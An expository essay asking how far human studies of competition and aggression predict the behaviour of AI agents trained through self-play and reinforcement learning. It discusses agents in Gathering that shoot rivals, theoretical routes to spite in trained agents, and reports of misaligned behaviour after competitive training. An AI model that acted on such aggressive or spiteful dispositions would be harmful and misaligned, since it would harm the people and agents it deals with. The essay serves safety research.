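# Limits of human competition evidence as a guide to trained AI agents

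## The question and the agents it concerns

Many AI agents learn by competing. Programs that beat the best human Go players learned largely by playing against themselves, and developers now use the same method on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two-player games, partly by having it play against a copy of itself, and this practice raised its scores on tests of mathematics and logic. Psychologists have studied competition for much longer, including whether practice at competing makes people more aggressive afterward.

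Evidence about human competition is a guide to trained agents only to the extent that similar causes are at work in both. If competing makes people more aggressive elsewhere, one could argue by analogy that agents trained to compete will presumably do harm in noncompetitive tasks. If it leaves people as they were, one could argue that the training is presumably safe. Suppose that losing makes people angry and that the anger outlasts the match. Anger is then the mediator, the state through which competition produces the harm, and the finding applies to an agent only if something in the agent has the same effect that anger has in people. The argument that training is safe can fail in the same way. People may stay peaceful after a match because they grew up with rules about which behavior is acceptable only during a game, and a program that has only ever played Go never learned such rules.

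### Competition, aggression and spite

Competition means any situation in which one party succeeds at least partly at another's expense. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. In the games of Li and colleagues, for example, the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Relative reward is broader and covers any reward that rises when rivals do worse, such as a reward for finishing high in a field of ten.

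Competition can also arise without relative reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a simple video game called Gathering, in which two agents pick apples on the same small map. Each agent gets 1 point per apple it picks, however many the other picks. But an apple one agent takes is gone until it grows back, so the agents still compete.

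Spillover is a change in behaviour that begins in a contest and appears outside it. An agent that is ruthless only at chess shows no spillover.

Aggression is harder to define. According to Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a teaching module for psychology students, most researchers use the word for behaviour intended to harm another person who does not want to be harmed. By this definition, a dentist who gives a painful injection is not aggressive, because the goal is to help, and neither is a pushy salesperson, who does not intend to hurt the customer.

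Intentions are hard to establish even in people. A social psychology textbook from CNM, a New Mexico community college, gives the example of a football player with a broken arm, who may be sure his opponent meant to injure him while the opponent denies it. Psychologists also distinguish affective aggression, which aims at the harm itself and is usually traced to anger, from instrumental aggression, which uses harm to get something else. The encyclopedia entry *Aggression* acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart because an observer has to infer the motive.

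The difficulty is worse with an AI agent. The agent acts on a policy, which is a learned rule that maps its observations to actions. In Gathering, the policy is a small neural network that takes in a picture of the nearby part of the map and picks one of eight actions. Nobody can interview this network, and there is no agreed way to tell from its weights whether it meant to hurt or just did what scored. A language model will answer questions about its intentions, but the answer is also a product of its training and need not describe what produced the act.

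So for agents the definition has to rest on behaviour. An agent is aggressive when it chooses to lower another's outcome although a harmless action would serve the task as well. This is less of a break with psychology than it may seem, because laboratory researchers already count acts. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* lists the usual tasks: participants can blast an opponent with unpleasant noise, take points that are worth money to another player, or decide how much very hot sauce to serve to someone who dislikes it. (The noise task, which is among the most common, is itself a contest of reaction times. A researcher who uses it to measure aggression "outside" competition has not quite left competition behind.)

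The game Gathering shows how a behavioural measure works for a policy and where such a measure can go wrong. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set number of frames. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit. Leibo and colleagues measured how often each agent fired while both were playing, and called this rate its aggressiveness. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

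That measure is looser than the definition above. When apples are scarce, removing a rival gives the shooter all the apples for a while, and no harmless action would work as well, so the shot doesn't count as aggression under that definition. It does count when apples are plentiful, because the shooter then gains almost nothing. A simple test of spillover would therefore be to train an agent under scarcity, move it to a map with plenty of apples, and compare its firing rate with that of an agent trained only where apples are plentiful.

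*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. The term covers vengefulness and hostility to a particular group. Spite is hard to identify from behaviour. An agent that fires its beam out of something like habit is aggressive but not necessarily spiteful, and a spiteful agent may never meet the conditions that would trigger its spite. An agent that gives something up to hurt a cheat may value the hurt, or it may be deterring the next cheat, and Macé and colleagues say that good tests for the difference still have to be developed.

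### How reward shapes a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and uses its policy to choose an action, the environment changes in response, and a reward function turns the result into a number. One complete run, such as a game from the first move to the result, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The training procedure uses rewards to make some actions more likely and others less likely. The word "reward" is slightly misleading because nothing in the method requires the agent to enjoy it.

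One family of methods, called policy gradients, does this very directly. The training program lets the agent play a batch of episodes with its current policy. For every action the agent took, it then adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, according to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability. R is the return of the episode, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the agent's normal return. The update therefore raises the log-probability of an action in proportion to how much better than usual the episode went, and lowers it if the episode went worse. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as giving more weight to actions that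 led to victory and less to those that led to defeat. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing the direction of learning on average.

An agent that wins 60% of its games, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has an average return of 0.2. With that average as the baseline, a win pushes up the probability of every action in the game with weight 0.8, and a loss pushes it down with weight 1.2.

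The update applies to every action, including those that don't affect the result. If an agent harms its opponent in a way that has no bearing on who wins, the update makes that harm more likely after each win and less likely after each loss, and over many games these changes cancel on average. This kind of training therefore neither teaches pointless harm nor removes it. It does reinforce harm that helps the agent win, because the increases then outweigh the decreases.

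*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In Li and colleagues' set-up, one model plays both sides, and the update treats each side in turn as the learner and the other side's moves as part of the environment. It has to score the sides separately because the two returns in a zero-sum game always average to zero, which would provide no learning signal. Self-play appeals to developers because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner.

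### From-scratch agents and language-model agents

A from-scratch agent starts with random weights and learns only from reward in its training environments. The apple-pickers in Gathering are from-scratch agents, although they learn by a different method, in which they estimate the future reward of each action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate. For a language-model agent, developers first pretrain a model to predict what comes next in a vast amount of human text. They then train it further with examples and reward, and finally set it to work writing code, negotiating or playing a game. The same update can be used to train both kinds of agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the formula above as a method for training language models.

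An agent trained from scratch begins by acting more or less at random, with no leaning towards kindness or cruelty, so it is roughly right to say that its dispositions come from reward. But the reward function alone does not determine them, because the environment also matters. All the agents in Gathering earned one point per apple, yet some learned to shoot constantly while others mostly picked fruit, depending on how fast apples grew back and how long a hit kept a rival away.

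Architecture also matters, because the policies in Gathering choose each action from the current picture alone and keep no record of earlier pictures. Such an agent cannot take revenge for a hit it suffered a hundred frames ago, even if revenge would increase its reward, because nothing in its input shows that the hit happened. The discount, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, matters as well. At the default of 0.99 per step, an apple a hundred steps away counts for only about 0.37 of an apple now, and the benefit of removing a rival always comes from later apples.

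For language-model agents, the claim is wrong. The update can only strengthen or weaken behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally, and a pretrained model has a wide range of behaviour. It can continue a threat, an apology, a revenge plot or a speech about fair play, because its training data contains thousands of each. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Their employer, Anthropic, calls human-like behaviour the apparent default in its summary, *The persona selection model*, and says developers do not have to work to instil it.

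That theory comes from a company writing about its own kind of product, but an experiment also gives it some support. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. Adding more text in which AI behaves well made the resulting assistants behave better on the paper's tests, and the improvement persisted through further training. So two models given the same later training can end up with different dispositions because their pretraining text differed. The further training in this experiment used example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. It did not include long reinforcement learning in contests, and it is unclear how much of the effect would survive that.

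### Why look at people at all

Researchers have been slow to test agents directly, though such tests might be preferable to human psychology if agents differ this much from people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents rewarded on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents trained on absolute performance. They also asked whether such effects persist after further training, or on tasks unlike those the agent trained on, which is the question of spillover. They judged that such questions "remain largely unanswered". Later work includes *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which reports more misaligned behaviour in nine of ten cases after training language models for competitive success, but the questions are still far from settled.

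There are two better reasons than scarcity to use evidence from human competition. First, language models learn from what people wrote, so human habits around winning and losing are part of their training data. Second, people evolved through a selection process that involved a good deal of competition. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders, and that competitive training could favour similar traits in machines. Only the second reason applies to an agent trained from scratch, and it provides only hypotheses to test.

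Macé and colleagues make the idea more precise by describing four ways training might produce a spiteful agent. Their arguments are theoretical rather than experimental.

Spite can work as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses just to hurt them, they tend to give in to its demands, and training may then favour spite because it leads others to give in. Games like Chicken, where each driver does best by swerving if the other is sure not to, could create this pressure. According to game theory, however, the advantage depends on others being able to observe the agent's spite.

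Spite can also be a proxy for reward. If training keeps whichever agent has the highest score, an agent can win by scoring more or by making every other agent score less. Harming the others is then a goal that brings reward directly, whether or not they react.

An agent may instead learn spite from human behaviour. If it is trained to imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, developing a preference for retaliation is one way to fit the data. Agents trained from scratch can't learn spite this way because they have no human data to imitate, but a language-model agent can do so before its first contest.

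Finally, spite can come from a failure of generalization, where a tendency that made sense in training goes too far in new situations. Human revenge, for example, probably evolved because it deters, yet people in laboratory games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, even though this deters no one. Macé and colleagues sketch how something similar could happen in a group of agents that learns to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as the threat works, no agent betrays another, so none carries out the punishment in training, and no reward signal corrects the punishment for being too harsh.

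## What competition does to people outside the contest

An argument from people to trained agents needs evidence that competition itself leads people to do harm outside the contest. Competition usually comes mixed with violence, excitement or exercise, so its effect has to be separated from theirs. Much of the early research looked at behaviour inside the game. Anderson and Morrow (1995), for example, had pairs of people take turns at Super Mario Brothers, and told some pairs to outdo each other and others to get as far as they could together. The competing players killed more of the creatures in the game. But killing creatures is part of playing Mario, and the experiment doesn't show how the same players would have treated a person afterwards.

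### Separating competition from violence

Most research on video games and aggression has focused on violent content. But violent games also tend to be more competitive than peaceful ones, so comparing a shooter with a puzzle game can't show whether violence or competition affects aggression. Adachi and Willoughby (2011), in *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior*, tried to separate their effects in experiments with Canadian undergraduates.

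In the first experiment, 42 students played either Conan, a game of sword fights, or Fuel, an off-road racing game, for 12 minutes. They rated Conan as far more violent, but rated the games about equally competitive, difficult and fast. Two or three minutes later, they took part in what seemed to be a separate study of food preferences. Each prepared a cup of hot sauce for a fictitious stranger who, according to a questionnaire, disliked spicy food and who would supposedly have to drink all of it. The aggression score combined the hotness of the sauce, which the student chose from four bottles, with the amount in the cup. Students who had played Conan scored no higher than those who had played Fuel.

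The second experiment also varied competition. Sixty students each played one of four games, with 15 students per game. The sauce score is the sum of two standardized values, so 0 is average.

| Game | Competitiveness (1–7) | Violence (1–7) | Heart rate before and during play | Hot sauce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal Kombat vs. DC Universe (one-on-one fighting) | 6.1 | 5.2 | 75 → 86 | 0.90 |
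| Fuel (racing) | 5.4 | 1.3 | 77 → 79 | 0.79 |
| Left 4 Dead 2 (shooting zombies) | 3.1 | 5.9 | 79 → 77 | −0.78 |
| Marble Blast Ultra (steering a marble through mazes) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 76 → 77 | −0.91 |

The choice of game accounted for 31% of the variation in sauce scores that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial η² = 0.31). Players of the two competitive games scored about 1.7 points higher than the rest, or roughly one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for 12 minutes of video game play.

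There are reasons to doubt that the true effect is nearly that large. The study used only one game of each kind, so anything else that Fuel and Mortal Kombat have in common could be responsible. Every student played a game, so it is also possible that the marble and zombie games made students kinder and the racing and fighting games had no effect. Adachi ran the sessions himself and presumably knew which game each student had played.

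The results across the games are also a little odd. Players rated Left 4 Dead 2 more than twice as competitive as Marble Blast Ultra, yet the sauce scores for the two games were almost the same. Adachi and Willoughby suggest that physical arousal may link competition to aggression, but heart rate rose by 11 beats a minute in Mortal Kombat and by 2 in Fuel, with nearly equal sauce scores. With 15 players per game, these oddities may just be noise, but noise on that scale would also affect the main result.

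### What hot sauce measures

The hot sauce task avoids a weakness of the noise task, in which a loud blast may simply help the participant win the next round. Participants gain nothing by serving hotter sauce, since the mildest would meet the task's requirements equally well. The task is a reasonable test of spillover because of this, and because the victim is someone the participant never competed against.

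It is harder to say what a high score means for behavior outside the laboratory. Among 26 students in the first experiment, the sauce score correlated with a questionnaire on aggressive traits at r = 0.32, which means the two measures shared about a tenth of their variation. Earlier studies had found similar values, but the correlation was not statistically significant in such a small group. Adachi and Willoughby knew of no study that had compared sauce scores with aggression in ordinary life. Ferguson and Rueda (2009) made that comparison for noise blasts and found that the settings people chose were unrelated to trait aggression, domestic violence or violent crime.

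The effect may also be brief. Adachi and Willoughby cite evidence that a violent game affects aggression for only five to ten minutes, and they ran their hot sauce test of aggression well within that window. A mood that fades within minutes is a poor model for a change in an agent's policy, which lasts until further training alters it.

### Later experiments

*Short-Term Effects of Competitive Video Games on Aggression* (Sun, Hao and Liu, 2023), a study in China, improved on one part of the design by using the same racing game for everyone. Some students raced against five computer-controlled cars, while others drove through levels alone. All of them then chose, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much chili powder to give a stranger who disliked it. The competitors chose 2.95 on average and the solo players 1.88. The averages were 1.11 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.11, 95% interval 0.39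 to 1.82).

Both groups played the same game, but their pay differed, and their playing time may have too. Solo players received a flat 50 yuan, whereas competitors were paid by rank, up to a stated maximum of 5 yuan (possibly a misprint for 50). Sun and colleagues give the playing time as 15 minutes in one place, but elsewhere say the competitors played three rounds of 15 minutes. If the competitors did play three times as long for at most a tenth of the money, that alone may have led them to give out more chili.

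The sample is also small. Only 35 students remained in the analysis, 19 in one group and 16 in the other, so a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result from a study of this size would exaggerate it at least threefold.

*Competitive Video Game Exposure Increases Aggression Through Impulsivity in Chinese Adolescents* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample, with 2,919 adolescents across a survey, an experiment and a longitudinal study. All three found more aggression with exposure to competitive games. Impulsivity helped to explain the long-term link, but the experiment did not confirm that it explains the short-term one. These results are useful support but not entirely independent of the chili experiment, since Yanling Liu is an author of both papers.

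A card-game experiment seems at first to contradict all this. In *Short-term exposure to aggressive card game* (Zhang, Teng and Zhu, 2025), 168 students played Saboteur, in which "miners" build a path to a gold mine while "saboteurs" break their tools and block the way. Saboteurs rated how much they had attacked or hurt someone during the game at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and miners at 2.4. Each player then picked 11 mazes for a stranger who would earn money by solving at least 10 of them in ten minutes, so players could hurt the stranger's chances by choosing hard mazes. Saboteurs were not significantly more aggressive than miners on this measure.

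The result does, however, test only whether people who do harm as part of a game go on doing it afterwards. It can't show whether competition makes people more aggressive than no competition, because both groups had been competing. Players did not detectably go on doing harm, perhaps because they treat harm within the rules as part of the game. But the experimenters planned their sample to find an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and could easily have missed one of 0.2.

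### Aggressive people and competitive games

None of these experiments can show what years of competing do to a person. Longitudinal studies can get closer, but they must account for the possibility that aggressive people choose competitive pastimes in the first place. Adachi and Willoughby (2013) addressed this possibility in a study of 1,492 adolescents at eight Ontario high schools. *Demolishing the Competition*, Adachi's doctoral thesis (2015), describes the study in full.

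The students answered a survey in each of four school years. To isolate competition from violence, the researchers asked about sports and racing games, which are competitive but mostly peaceful. They measured aggression with questions such as how often the student had pushed or shoved someone that year. They then estimated two relationships at once, which in simplified form are

$$A_{t+1} = \alpha A_t + \beta C_t + \dots \qquad\qquad C_{t+1} = \gamma C_t + \delta A_t + \dots$$

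where A is aggression, C is competitive play, t is the school year, and the dots stand for background variables and everything left unexplained. The coefficient β captures what competitive play adds to a forecast of next year's aggression when this year's aggression is already in the forecast. If competing makes people aggressive, β should be positive. If aggressive people seek out competition, δ should be.

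Both associations were positive, and they did not differ significantly in size. Playing puzzle, quiz and similar games did not predict later aggression. Gambling showed a related pattern. Playing cards for money and betting on sport predicted later aggression, but entering charity draws did not. However, more aggressive students later entered more charity draws, which Adachi suspects reflects a general taste for risk.

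These effects are small. The standardized coefficients between competitive activities and aggression ran from about 0.03 to 0.11 in either direction. Aggression scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, so even at 0.11, a student one standard deviation higher in competitive play would score about 0.05 points higher on aggression a year later. These effects could add up over a childhood, but four annual surveys can't show whether they do.

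The equations also do not prove that β is a causal effect. The researchers controlled for gender, parents' education, the number of computers at home and participation in real sports. A stable trait they did not control for, such as impulsivity, could still lead teenagers both to play competitive games and to become more aggressive over time. Chen and colleagues treat impulsivity as something that competitive games increase, but the same correlations could arise if impulsive teenagers were drawn to competitive games and also got into more fights.

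Adachi and Willoughby later surveyed 1,132 university students over four years, controlling for drinking and online gambling, among other things. This time they also estimated the effect of what fighting games and sports games have in common, which they took to be competition. From all his studies, Adachi concludes that competition may predict aggression better than violence does, in both the short and long term. But fighting games and sports games also share fast action, and people who play a lot of both spend many hours gaming, so either of these could explain the effect instead.

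A developer decides what an agent trains on, so self-selection has no direct counterpart in agent training, and only the effect of competing itself (β) could be informative about agents. A plain correlation between competing and aggression in people mixes that effect with self-selection (δ) and would exaggerate what competition does.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Adam Smith expected markets to civilize people, while Karl Marx expected them to bring out dishonesty. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment to test how competition affects moral behaviour, with one competitive condition and one control condition. The organizers required real money and forbade deception, but let each team define competition and moral behaviour. They randomly assigned about 400 participants to each experiment and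 obtained 18,123 complete observations.

This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the video-game studies. The samples are large, and the average includes every experiment, even those that found no effect and might otherwise have gone unpublished. The pooled effect was d = −0.085 (95% interval −0.147 to −0.022), where a negative value means that competition made behaviour less moral. An effect this small is hard to notice. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the competitor would behave less morally than the other about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

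The evidence for even this small effect is slightly fragile. Huber and colleagues had decided in advance to call a result statistically significant only if its p-value was below 0.005. The effect missed that threshold with each team's own analysis (p = 0.008) but met it with a standardized analysis (p = 0.004). When the designs were split by other teams' ratings, the lower-rated half provided evidence of an effect and the higher-rated half did not. That comparison deserves little weight, however, because the ratings explained almost none of the variation in results.

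The variation between experiments is more striking than the average effect. In the teams' own analyses, eight designs produced at least suggestive evidence that competition worsens behaviour, two showed that it improves behaviour, and the other 35 showed neither. Chance would produce some variation, but Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects also differ between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve moral behaviour in about three designs out of ten. So the effect of competition depends heavily on what people compete for and what they can do to each other.

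That is a reason for caution about the hot sauce studies. They found effects more than ten times as large, but they tried only a handful of games and very similar measures of aggression, and a different set-up might have produced a much smaller effect or even the opposite one. Part of the gap may be real, because the online experiments did not measure aggression as such. The outcome was cheating or deception in 23 of them, donations to charity in nine, generosity towards other participants in nine, and something else in the remaining four. The teams could also measure cheating within the contest itself, where it may benefit the cheater, so the pooled figure does not isolate spillover.

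### Sport

Sport involves months of practice, which laboratory experiments lack. *Impact of sports interventions on aggressive behavior among adolescents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 studies, with 1,811 participants in total, that compared young people in a sports or exercise programme with a control group. For aggression, Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples, was 0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 1.16.

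A positive g here means less aggression in the sports group, so the estimate leans towards sport reducing aggression in young people. The interval is very wide, covering everything from a modest increase in aggression to a very large decrease. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore leaves the question open and doesn't prove that sport is harmless. The individual results disagreed strongly, and Wang and colleagues also found signs that studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished.

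The result for hostility, meaning resentful or suspicious attitudes towards others, was clearer. Five studies consistently found a reduction (g = 0.29, interval 0.13 to 0.45). Much of that certainty comes from one Israeli trial of after-school sport with 649 pupils, and without it the interval just includes zero. Most of the studies also relied on self-reports, and children who have spent months hearing about fair play from a coach may know which answers sound good.

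Even a firm result would be hard to attribute to competition. The programmes include volleyball, soccer and judo, but also yoga, swimming and water gymnastics for children of about five. Team sports also involve exercise, friends, adult supervision and practice at following rules, any of which could offset a harmful effect of competing. Isolating the effect of competition would require comparing children who play the same sport under the same coaches, some in a league and some without keeping score.

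### How much weight the human findings can bear

The best-supported conclusion is that a short competition has little effect on moral behaviour on average, and that the effect varies a good deal with the set-up. Researchers still dispute whether competition leads to aggression against outsiders. Laboratory experiments provide evidence that it does, but they are small and measure people minutes after play. Among adolescents, competitive gaming is weakly associated with aggression over the years, but researchers have not established how much of the link is due to competition.

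This evidence cannot support a firm prediction about agents. Even if an agent reacted to competition exactly as people do, a forecast of its behaviour would have to range from slight improvement to substantial harm, depending on the contest and on what was measured afterwards. Agents also differ from people in ways that could push the result in either direction, which adds to the uncertainty.

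## How to tell whether a human finding carries over to an agent

Researchers often study one population to learn about another. Toxicologists give a chemical to rats to find out whether it harms people, and governments try a job scheme in one city before adopting it elsewhere. Philosophers of science call this extrapolation. Applying findings from an experiment on Canadian undergraduates to a trained neural network is also extrapolation, but the two differ much more than the populations in those examples.

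The simplest rule is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason why it wouldn't. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this rule makes extrapolation easier to justify when people know less about the two populations, because they can name fewer differences. For example, the rule would more easily justify applying the hot sauce experiments to an AI system if nobody had examined that system.

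### Adjusting a finding for a new population

A more careful approach is to state what the two populations must have in common. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) did this mathematically in *External Validity*. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments on the old one and observations of the new one. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the overall effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in each age group.

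Statistics alone cannot show which adjustment is right. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills matter only because they correlate with age. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the result applies as it stands. The same data can fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know, or assume, why the cities differ.

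For competition, the variable of interest is usually a mediator. Let x be the condition (a contest or a control task), z the mediator (angry or calm), and y harm done afterwards. The formula is then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\; P^*(z \mid do(x))$$

The star marks the new population, and do(x) means that an experimenter imposes the condition instead of observing who happens to compete. For each state z, the formula takes the rate of harm among the original subjects in that state and weights it by how often the condition produces that state in the new population. This assumes that the populations differ only in how often the mediator occurs, so two subjects in the same condition and state must be equally likely to do harm, whichever population they come from.

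For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that 30% of angry people and 10% of calm people harm a stranger when they get the chance, whether or not they have just competed. A contest makes 40% of people angry, and the control task makes 10% angry. The rate of harm is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% after the contest and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% after the control task, so competing adds 6 percentage points.

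An agent that never gets angry is always in the calm state, so the formula predicts 10% harm in both conditions and no effect of competition. But the 10% comes from calm people and may not hold for the agent. Calm people may leave strangers alone because of sympathy, upbringing or fear of trouble, and the agent may have none of these.

| Invented case | Angry after contest / control | Harm after contest / control | Effect of competing |
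|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% / 10% | 18% / 12% | +6 points |
| Agent without anger that behaves like calm people | 0% / 0% | 10% / 10% | 0 |
| Agent without anger that does more harm in general | 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| Agent without anger whose contests rewarded harm | 0% / 0% | 25% / 10% | +15 points |

An agent that harms others half the time under both conditions also shows no effect of competition, but it is still unsafe. In the last case, competition does more damage than it does in people, and anger is not the cause. Showing that an agent lacks a human mediator therefore rules out one route to harm but does not rule out others.

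The formula can also fail if hot-tempered people are both quicker to anger and readier to do harm even when calm. Those who stay calm after a contest would then be mostly even-tempered, and their 10% wouldn't show what everyone would do without anger. An agent that cannot get angry also differs from a person who could have gotten angry but didn't. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026), a review, lists positivity among the assumptions behind adjustments of this kind. Positivity requires, roughly, that the study include subjects like those in the new population, but no psychology experiment includes subjects who learned everything they know from a score.

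### Differences that adjustment cannot fix

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. A variable may be more common in one population than in the other, it may have a stronger or even opposite effect, or the causal pathway may be missing. Reweighting corrects only for differences in how common a variable is. Extra tutoring may help pupils at one school get more out of their lessons but hurt pupils at another, where classmates look down on those who need it. Counting the tutored pupils at the second school won't show that the effect is reversed there.

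Students in Ontario and China may differ mainly in how often they get angry and how strongly they react, but an agent may not go through the same steps at all. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such possible differences by drawing a diagram of causes and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If an analyst has to mark all of them, the old population provides no information about the new one. An agent trained from scratch is close to this case, at least for explanations that involve feelings. A language-model agent is harder to place. It has learned from human text how people describe anger and what they do next, but this doesn't show that the same steps take place inside it.

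### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Steel proposed a method he calls comparative process tracing for cases where the populations are known to differ. According to Russo's (2009) summary in *Comparative process tracing*, researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the mechanism in the target population at the points where the two are most likely to differ.

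Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal people resemble. People who had eaten aflatoxin did have more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Trott describes how researchers instead compared the stages by which each species metabolises the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Laboratory experiments on human cells also showed DNA damage like that in rats. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide, without having traced the whole process in a living person.

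A late stage is especially informative if every effect has to pass through it. If the poison affects that stage in people as it does in rats, any earlier differences evidently didn't block the effect.

Steel also offers a theorem about when the direction of an effect carries over, even if its size does not. In Russo's summary, a cause that promotes an effect in the studied population also promotes it in the target if at least some members of the target have an intact version of the mechanism. The theorem requires that the pathways from cause to effect do not work in opposite directions. Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, discusses a well-known case where they do. Birth control pills raise the risk of blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes clots.

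Competition may well have opposing effects, as the pill does. A contest could anger people and also teach them to control themselves, and the 45 experiments that Huber and colleagues collected pointed in different directions. Their small average effect might come from larger effects that nearly cancel out. If so, an agent could have the pathway that leads to harm without the one that restrains it, and competing would worsen its behavior much more than it worsens people's. An agent could also have only the restraining pathway, and competing would then improve its behavior.

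### Questions for each mechanism

The formula and the comparison of stages lead to three questions about any explanation of why competing makes people harmful. Does the agent have the starting state the explanation assumes? Does it have the process that turns competition into harm? Does anything persist in the agent after the contest ends?

The starting state is whatever the mechanism needs in order to start. If anger explains the human finding, the agent must be able to become angry at a rival. If group loyalty explains it, the agent must be attached to a side. If incentives explain it, the agent needs only a reward that depends on winning, which is easy to find because a developer wrote it. In terms of the formula, the question is whether the mediator can occur in the new population at all.

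Even if an agent has a state like anger, it may not lead to harm. A language model might respond to a defeat with furious complaints and then divide the next prize fairly. Training might also make its tone polite without reducing the damage it does. Researchers who measured anger by the model's wording would be misled in both cases, because wording and harm would not be linked as they are in people. They would need to change the supposed anger directly, or at least vary what provokes it, and see whether the model's harmful choices change too.

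The effects of a contest persist differently in people and agents. People leave a match with moods, memories and habits. In an agent, a contest can affect later behavior through the parameters or through a record that the agent takes into the next task, such as the conversation so far or saved notes. If a language model plays a game with its parameters fixed and then starts afresh with no record, it is the same model as before. Training on games does change the parameters, and the model uses the changed parameters in every later task.

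So it is important to match the human study to the agent's situation. Playing a racing game for twelve minutes is most like a language model playing a match and then getting another task in the same conversation. Years of competitive sport are more like training, though only loosely. A contest can have a lasting effect on the agent itself only by changing the parameters or the record, so these are also the kind of late stage that Steel recommends checking. The policies in Gathering have no memory, so only their parameters matter.

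### The extrapolator's circle

All of this faces a general objection, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that an agent shares a human mechanism, researchers have to study the agent. But if they study it closely enough to establish that competition produces a certain state in it, and that this state produces harm, they already know that competition produces harm in the agent and no longer need the human evidence.

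He replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Researchers need to check only the stages where a difference is likely, or a late stage that would reveal earlier differences, and can rely on evidence from the original population for the rest. The aflatoxin researchers supposedly did this, although Khosrowi notes that Reiss (2010), reviewing Steel's book, questioned whether they had escaped the circle.

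Weinberger objects that Steel's reply assumes much of what is at issue. Steel rejects simple induction, but his method still assumes that the two populations are alike at every stage nobody examines. This is often reasonable in biology, where researchers know a great deal about how species differ. The reply helps less with agents than with rats, because researchers have no comparable knowledge of where people and neural networks differ, and the two have no common ancestor to make similarity the natural starting assumption. Training on human text gives some reason to expect a language model to behave like people in familiar situations, but it is weaker evidence that the intermediate stages that produce the behavior are alike.

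Khosrowi adds that the method works better for explaining something that has already happened than for predicting the effect of something new. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxin and some had developed cancer. But suppose a charity wants to know whether free bed nets would reduce malaria in a region that has never had them. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Existing data from the region can't show how people there would use them. A developer has the same problem when predicting what competitive training would do to a model that has never had any. Khosrowi suggests asking the people in the region how they would use the nets. A developer could ask a language model how it would behave after training, but its answer would be weaker evidence than theirs.

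### Testing the agent itself

The circle is a serious problem when researchers cannot study the target directly, as when they want to know how a poison affects people. They can often study agents directly. They can make two copies of a model, train one on games with relative reward and the other on similar tasks without it, and then give both a task in which harming someone is possible but unnecessary. If the amount of training and the difficulty of the tasks match, a consistent difference in harm over repeated runs is the effect of competition. Researchers can calculate this effect without any psychology, and the copies start out identical, unlike any two groups of students.

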